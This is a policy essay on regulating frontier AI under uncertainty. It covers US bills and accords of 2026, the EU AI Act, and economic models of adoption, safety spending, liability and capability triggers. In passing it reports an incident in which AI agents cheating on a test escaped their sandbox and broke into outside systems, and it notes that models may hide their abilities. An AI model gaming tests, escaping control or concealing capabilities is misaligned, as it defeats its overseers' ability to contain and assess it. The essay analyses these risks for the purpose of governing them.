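Because OpenAI is an American company, the decision whether to impose rules fell largely to the White House and Congress. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Senate negotiators were working by 14 September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Congress had almost no chance of acting before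 the November elections.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord. Its main provisions, such as internal and external safety audits, are voluntary, but it leaves room for later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The accord became more specific on 3 December, when administration officials and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that each company would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", the kind of access that occurred in July. But the accord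 remains nonbinding, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

More than two dozen US House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, the caucus will assess the cause and inform Congress's response. It cannot compel companies to answer its questions.

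By early December there were also three substantial bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A separate proposal from Sen. Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.

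| Response | Did it bind anyone by early December 2026? | Harm it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Senate draft, September | No | Unsafe models in general |
| White House accord, 29 September | No | Model safety in general |
| House caucus, November | No | Incidents, including ones like July's |
| Accord deadlines, 3 December | No | Mainly the harm already seen |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | No | Both: liability for break-ins, and limits on the growth of capabilities |
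| MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | No | Mainly larger harm not yet seen |
| Ban on superintelligence | No | Larger harm not yet seen |

The White House seems closer to the resilient reading, in which the companies can fix the fault themselves. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and the December deadlines mostly concern internal teams, auditors and boards. But Hashim and colleagues think a licensing law would in effect formalise the administration's existing approach, so the government may have been more closely involved than this suggests. Trump may also oppose rules for economic reasons, whatever he believes about the danger.

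The sponsors of the three bills were closer to the vulnerable reading, since powers to block models and limit their growth go well beyond what would have prevented the July attack. Some Republicans shared the concern. Sen. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped the two parties could find common ground on "catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately.

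### How much of this was a response to the break-ins?

Some of these efforts began before the attack. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill on frontier AI in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). California legislators had been working on audits for years. OpenAI gave two separate reasons for tightening its safeguards, the attack and the abilities of its upcoming Astra model.

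Congress might have taken up AI in late 2026 even without the July attack, because politicians had other reasons to act. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, though these measures had more to do with electricity and water than with escaping agents. Democrats won both houses. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset then added to the anger at technology companies.

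The content of the measures is better evidence than their timing that the break-ins prompted them. Public anger might lead to rules on data centres or chip exports, but it would not obviously lead the White House to ask for controls on models that enter systems unexpectedly. The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act also closely fits the July attack. The FRONTIER Act allows a rough before-and-after comparison, because Lau and colleagues reported in December that its Democratic sponsor, Rep. Lori Trahan, was expanding its incident-reporting rules. But she was revising the bill after her party had won control of Congress, and might have wanted a stronger one anyway.

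The break-ins probably shaped the details of the official response, but it is much less clear that they led officials to give more weight to extreme risks. Industry leaders had warned of catastrophe for years before July. According to AP, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". An attack by agents trying to cheat on a test shows that models can escape control, but it is weak evidence about whether that estimate is right.

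### The case that stronger rules would be an overreaction

Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry, which he regards as vital to global competition and the stock market. The facts of the July attack partly support his position. It happened in a test with reduced safeguards, the known damage was modest, and the company responsible halted profitable work though no law required it to. A strict law based on that attack might also guard against the wrong danger, since OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

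OpenAI acted only after another company had suffered a breach, and outsiders still rely on OpenAI for much of what they know about the incident. Auditors whom a company chooses and pays may help, but the government can do little under a nonbinding accord if the company ignores them.

Whether binding rules would be an overreaction depends largely on harm that nobody has seen. Suppose break-ins like July's happen 10 times a year and do 1 unit of damage each, and a licensing system costing 100 units a year would prevent a fifth of them. Judged by the damage seen so far, the system would prevent 2 units of damage a year and be a clear waste. If one break-in in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe that does 100,000 units of damage, the system would prevent about 202 units a year on average and be worth having. If the chance is one in 10,000, it would prevent only about 22 units a year, which is less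 than it costs.

METR's 44 cases cannot show which figure is closer. Even if all of them were comparable and each could have led to a catastrophe, 44 incidents without one would rule out, at the 95% confidence level, only a chance of catastrophe above about 7% per incident. Opponents of stronger rules can therefore cite the absence of a catastrophe as evidence against the highest estimates, but not as evidence that the remaining risk is too small to regulate.

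## Designing AI rules when extreme outcomes cannot be estimated

The argument over the July break-ins depended on the probability that such an incident ends in catastrophe, which nobody knew. Regulators have to choose rules without knowing it, and they must decide early whether to act now or wait for better evidence.

Suppose a technology earns 10 units a year for two years but has a 2% chance of being dangerous, in which case using it causes a single loss of 1,000. Using it now earns 20 and has an expected loss of 20, so its expected net value is zero. Waiting a year gives up 10 units of earnings. But if a perfect test during that year would show whether the technology is dangerous, people would use it only in the 98% of cases where it is safe, and waiting would be worth 0.98 × 10, or 9.8. This gain over using it now is the option value of waiting.

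Waiting is no longer the better choice if the test catches only half of dangerous cases. The technology then passes 99% of the time, and a 1% chance of the loss remains. Waiting and then using the technology if it passes is worth 9.9 − 10, or −0.1, slightly less than using it at once. Waiting a year without any test and then using it is worth −10. Delay is worthwhile only if it produces knowledge, and here the test has to catch just over half of the dangerous cases. If the chance of danger is below about 1%, even a perfect test is not worth a year's delay.

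A government that postpones a rule does not get this option value unless something else limits use of the technology until the evidence arrives. Otherwise companies go on using it, and the government has in effect chosen to allow that use now. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that the case for intervening can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing a border may stop a disease in its first weeks, when little is known about it, but not after it has spread.

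Sometimes a danger can be discovered only by using the technology, and then a small trial may be better than waiting. Suppose a first year at a tenth of the normal scale earns 1 unit, shows whether the technology is dangerous, and does a tenth of the harm if it is. The trial year is worth −1, a gain of 1 minus an expected loss of 2, and the second year is worth 9.8, for a total of 8.8. But if even small-scale use would cause the full loss of 1,000, the total falls to −9.2. Trials therefore suit harms that grow with the number of users much better than harms that a single copy of a model could cause.

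### How fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, so the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first and the most dangerous ones last.

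Their illustration starts with a 20% chance of disaster. They chose twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts because they also wanted to count lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then cannot switch away from it, and suffer damage worth one to five times their output. On these assumptions, and with the old technology improving by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

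A better technology should spread more slowly in sectors where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. The damage grows along with the technology's abilities, and a short delay gives up relatively little when large benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

The starting probability of disaster has a large effect on when adoption happens. If it is 2% instead of 20%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 14 years at the lower rate of improvement and 23 years at the higher one. Some of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts no better than the old one. With a 20% chance of disaster and the lower rate, even the safest sectors wait about 18 years, partly because they have little to gain at first.

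A more serious limitation for AI rules is that, in this model, the timing of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Slow adoption reduces the number of sectors that get stuck but does not prevent the disaster. The assumption about timing fits one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, in which schools come to depend on language models and then find that the models harm learning. It does not fit an AI system that helps one person make a biological weapon, which could cause a catastrophe with hardly any adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret their conclusions with caution, and note that early adoption might increase the risk or teach people how to use the technology safely.

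### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will be developed and asks how much a country should pay to make it safer. He begins with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than the country produces per person in a year.

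The central case assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The central case gives no weight to future generations.

| Assumed chance of extinction | Best annual spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

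In Jones's formula, the best level of spending falls to zero once the assumed risk is down to about 0.24%. An estimate of 0.2% therefore justifies spending nothing, while an estimate of 1% justifies spending nearly a sixth of national output. No existing evidence could show which estimate is right.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the chance of extinction from between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was zero in a third of the runs. But a government has to set its budget before it knows which assumptions are true. If it thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, it should act on the average of 1% and spend 15.8% of output, even though it would spend nothing if it knew the lower figure was correct.

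The simulations still depend on a guess, because Jones had to choose the range. When he let the chance go up to 10%, average optimal spending rose to 20.7% and the share of runs in which it was zero fell to 13%. Nobody has measured how much the spending would reduce the risk, either. If it could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, optimal spending in the central case would drop from 15.8% to 5.9%. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was. His calculation is best read as an argument that small-sounding risks can justify large budgets, and it gives regulators little help in choosing between rules.

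### Expected loss, precaution and fixed limits

Both models rely on expected loss, which requires a probability. Two other approaches seem to require less information. Strict precaution is based only on the worst possible outcome. A fixed limit forbids anything whose chance of causing a disaster is above a stated level, such as 1%.

The table applies the three rules to two proposals that could each cause a loss of 1,000 units.

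| | Worth 30 units, 2% chance of disaster | Worth 2 units, 0.5% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Allow, because 30 exceeds 20 | Refuse, because 2 is less than 5 |
| Strict precaution | Refuse | Refuse |
| Limit of 1% | Refuse | Allow |

The fixed limit gives the opposite answer to expected loss in both cases, because it ignores what each proposal is worth. Its advantage is that a regulator can announce it in advance and outsiders can check whether the regulator keeps to it. But it still requires an estimate of the probability. Engineers can estimate this for a nuclear reactor from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model. A limit on each product also allows the total risk to grow. If every release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, 100 releases together have nearly a 10% chance.

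Environmental and public health law has long used precaution to justify acting before anyone has proved harm. Kolt and colleagues note that precaution often requires people who want to do something risky to show first that it is safe. Critics say it gives up too many benefits, and Cass Sunstein has long argued that it can forbid every option. Releasing a powerful biology model might help someone start a pandemic, while withholding it might leave the world without a treatment for the next natural pandemic. Both choices could kill millions, so a planner who looks only at the worst case has to reject both. The planner could choose by comparing how likely the two outcomes are, but doesn't know those probabilities.

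Kolt and colleagues propose a narrower kind of precaution for dangers that spread quickly through connected systems. Delay multiplies the harm from such dangers, while the cost of early safeguards often grows steadily. If the damage doubles every month and extra safeguards cost 5 units a month, acting three months early costs 15 units, while acting three months late makes the damage eight times as large. This gives regulators a reason to treat a self-spreading computer attack differently from a biased hiring tool. But it does not always settle which choice is safer. In the pandemic example, the deaths that the missing treatment would have prevented would multiply too.

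### What the European Union chose

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, combines several of these approaches. It bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, must be assessed before they reach the market. Most other uses face light rules or none. Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as support for this kind of approach, which keeps a new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people know more about it.

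In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, a supervised student paper, Fry (2025) objects that nobody can calculate the chance or size of the harm from some AI technologies, so sorting them by risk suggests more knowledge than regulators have. This is a fair warning about the labels, but the categories depend mostly on a system's purpose, which officials can observe without knowing any probabilities. Sorting by purpose works less well for a general-purpose model, which has no single use.

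The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply either way.

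The Act defines systemic risk by effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable". Kolt and colleagues criticise this definition for largely ignoring how unpredictable AI is and how failures cascade. The foreseeability test is a weakness, because the worst outcomes may be ones that nobody has thought of. But the definition also requires that the harm can spread at scale "across the value chain", which covers failures passed from one model to the many products built on it.

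Enforcement has been gradual. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could fine their developers only from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By the end of 2026, the Commission had held this power for less than five months, too short a time to judge it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

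The European rules use most of the instruments in the table below. Each responds to a failure described earlier, and each needs different information.

| Instrument | Information needed | Failure it addresses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several scenarios | Different ways in which harm could happen | British plans built on one scenario for each kind of disease | Writers choose familiar or dramatic stories |
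| Testing and reporting | Tests that can detect the danger | Companies knowing more than governments | Weak tests give reassuring results |
| Capability triggers | A measurable ability linked to harm | Officials in 1976 not saying in advance what would change the plan | The ability appears suddenly or testers miss it |
| Burden on developers | A standard of proof | Waiting while outsiders look for proof of danger | Nobody can meet the standard, or paperwork satisfies it |
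| Liability and insurance | Who caused a loss, and its size | Companies bearing only part of the harm | The loss exceeds what the company can pay |
| Review dates | The assumptions behind the rule | The 1976 programme continuing as its assumptions failed | Officials skip the review or misread a quiet period |

### Several scenarios, and someone else to price them

Planners who write more scenarios consider a wider range of dangers, but they still do not know how much weight to give each one. Insurers faced this problem in 2024, when a US government terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. No such attack has happened, so they had to work from a detailed description of the bomb, the street corner and the wind.

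*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar exercise for AI. A team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimates its likelihood and cost. An agency adds the result to its estimate of the total risk, publishes both, and commissions another story.

One argument is that an analyst who relies on past events will underestimate the total expected loss. Suppose three possible catastrophes have never occurred, but each has a 0.5% chance of happening in any year and would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Together they add 15 units a year to the expected loss. Without a formal exercise, an analyst who notices only a fifth of this would count 3 units and miss 12.

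This result follows almost directly from the assumption that the underwriters are right on average. The terrorism exercise gives little support for that assumption, because insurers mainly estimated how large the loss would be. An insurer can count the buildings near a street corner and look up their value. Estimating how often an AI model will help someone attack a city is much harder, and insurers will have no claims to reveal their mistakes. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates have no "reality check" until a catastrophe occurs.

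Their method could also make governments overreact, a danger they examine. Suppose 20 scenarios each add 1 unit to a technology's expected annual loss, and an agency will ban the technology if the total passes 50. The underwriters then consider a new scenario that would cause a loss of 100,000 units. If its true annual chance is one in a million, it should add 0.1 units. If they put the chance at one in 1,000, it adds 100, and the agency bans the technology because of one bad estimate.

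Carpenter and colleagues rely on separating writers from underwriters to prevent this, since people who did not invent a story find it easier to doubt. But their argument assumes that the underwriters make smaller errors as the imagined disaster gets larger. The experiments on fear described earlier suggest this assumption may be optimistic.

Adding details to a scenario makes it more vivid but less likely. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through the New York subway. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is about 3%. Underwriters should therefore price a group of similar attacks instead of one exact version, and make sure they do not count the same attack in two groups.

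The separation between writers and underwriters still seems worth copying. The European code asks developers to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, which is better than relying on one, but the developer also estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Asking outsiders for a second estimate would be inexpensive, and officials could look more closely where the two estimates differ widely. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and that a scenario should include what people would do to prevent the disaster.

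### Testing, reporting and triggers

Tests are most valuable when a regulator has decided what to do with the results. Kolt and colleagues suggest that officials should sometimes tighten safety standards after interim results show a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final report. Acting early makes sense for steps that are easy to reverse, such as limiting access to a model for a month. It is riskier for permanent rules, because early results will sometimes be false alarms.

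Reassuring results are harder to use. Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams planned a biological attack, some with help from a language model. The model made little difference to their plans. That was useful evidence about the models of the time, but policymakers can infer almost nothing from it about later models, or about what the same teams might have achieved with more practice.

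Reporting requirements can reveal problems that tests missed. Under the European code, a developer must make a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model. This covers thefts that injure nobody, which California's law leaves out. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, even though testing can lead to serious incidents, as when agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Because of this exemption, the Act may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

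A capability trigger links a test result to a decision in advance. Carpenter and colleagues cite a proposal for such "if-then" commitments by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. A developer might promise, for example, not to release a model without specified safeguards if it can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. People who disagree about how soon a model will be able to do this can still agree on what to do if one can. A trigger also requires little of developers until a model reaches it, unlike a rule that applies to every model from the start.

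A rule's trigger has to measure something closely connected to the harm. Tests of a model's abilities do this better than thresholds for computing power, but they can miss a danger if testers ask the wrong questions or the model hides what it can do.

AI abilities can also appear suddenly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved about 2% of them, and then OpenAI's o3 solved over 25%. A trigger set at 10% would have given no warning before o3's result. Developers can reduce this problem by testing more often and setting the trigger well below the dangerous level, although a lower trigger will produce more false alarms.

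The European code asks developers to define levels of risk based on what their models can do, and to state which safeguards each level requires. The companies choose the levels, as they do in California. That is defensible while they know the most about their own models, but it lets a company under commercial pressure raise the threshold for a level just before its model reaches it. Requiring the regulator's consent to raise a threshold, but not to lower one, would make this harder.

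### Who has to show that a model is safe

When the evidence is poor, the party that has to prove its case will usually lose. Some writers want governments to carry the burden of proof. Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian case for "permissionless innovation" in *Radical Optionality*. Under this approach, the government enforces existing laws and helps the industry set voluntary standards, and a developer can release a model unless someone shows that it breaks the law.

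One advantage of putting the burden on developers is that they have the model, the test results and the staff who understand both. It also gives them a reason to improve their tests, since better evidence lets them release sooner. Drug companies already work under a similar rule, but Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine spent over a century developing ways to describe and measure the harms of drugs. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, for example, but nobody has a complete list of what a frontier model might do wrong, so a developer can at best show that certain known dangers are absent.

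A safety standard can be too high to meet, as it was in the early version of SB 1047. A regulator that insists on near-certainty about every danger effectively bans new models, even if unintentionally. But one that accepts a well-written safety document instead may allow dangerous models and give the public false confidence.

The earlier two-year example suggests when it is worth requiring developers to prove safety before release. This requirement delays release, so it is worthwhile if it leads to tests that separate dangerous models from safe ones. If developers have no way to produce such evidence, the requirement only postpones or forfeits the models' benefits. Regulators could therefore start with dangers that already have reasonably good tests, and use other instruments for the rest.

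The European Union's AI Act splits the burden in a similar way. A developer must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The developer of a general-purpose model must assess and document its risks, but does not need permission to release it. The most capable models therefore face a lighter burden than a program that sorts job applications. This makes more sense as a judgement about what developers can currently prove than as a way to prevent catastrophes.

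### Liability, insurance and taxes

In the adoption model, private companies move too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Making them pay for harm would correct this without requiring the government to estimate probabilities, since companies that expect to pay have their own reasons to estimate them. A court would need to know only who caused the loss and how large it was, although proving that a particular AI model caused a disaster might be difficult.

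Legal liability works much better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss to everyone is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It will spend too little on safety even if it knows the odds exactly and the courts work perfectly. If a disaster were large enough to destroy the courts, victims could not sue at all.

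Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. An insurer that had to cover the first $200 billion of damage would want to inspect the model, and its premium would give officials an outside estimate of the risk. But insurers prefer independent losses, and a flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers may therefore exclude catastrophes or set premiums mostly by guesswork.

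A tax on use would collect the money before any disaster, so bankruptcy would not matter. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the ideal tax is proportional to the probability of disaster and to the harm that the company ignores. In their example, a company that ignores annual damage equal to its whole output should at first pay about 36% of its output if the technology improves at the lower rate, and 250% at the higher one. If the starting chance of disaster is 2% instead of 20%, the tax falls to 3.6% and 25%. The formula is sound within the model, but a legislature could use it to justify almost any tax by changing these assumptions.

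Europe has made limited use of liability. The European Commission proposed special rules for harm caused by AI in 2022 and abandoned them in 2025. A revised law on defective products, which member countries had until December 2026 to adopt, covers software. It will help people injured by faulty products, but it was not designed for trillion-dollar losses.

### Review dates

Any rule based on poor evidence will probably need changing. A review date gives officials an occasion to change it and makes an early rule less of a commitment. The review is most useful when officials write down at the start what they assumed and what evidence would change their minds, which nobody did for the swine flu programme. Without that record, the same people tend to start a new argument at the review.

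The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether its lists of banned and high-risk uses need amending, and lets it change some provisions without a new law. Kolt and colleagues observe that it is unclear what information would persuade the EU to add a use to the high-risk list or remove one. They see this as partly a strength, since no list of conditions could anticipate everything. A reasonable compromise would be to name a few findings that must lead to a review, such as a model passing a specified capability test, and leave officials free to act on others.

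Reviews can fail because officials skip them, as when a British pandemic board went a year without meeting. A legislature can guard against this by deciding in advance whether a rule lapses or continues if nobody acts. Delay helps the rule's opponents if it lapses and its supporters if it continues. For an extreme risk, letting the rule continue is usually safer, unless the rule is very burdensome. A fixed timetable may also be too slow. If an AI capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between annual reviews, so scheduled reviews work best alongside triggers tied to capability levels.

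The hardest part of a review is interpreting a period in which nothing went wrong. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, society initially believes there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. Two years without a disaster should lower that estimate only to about 18.4%, and after 20 such years it would still be above 8%. Officials who relax a rule after two years therefore need a better reason than the absence of a disaster, such as improved tests or safeguards that have stopped real attacks.
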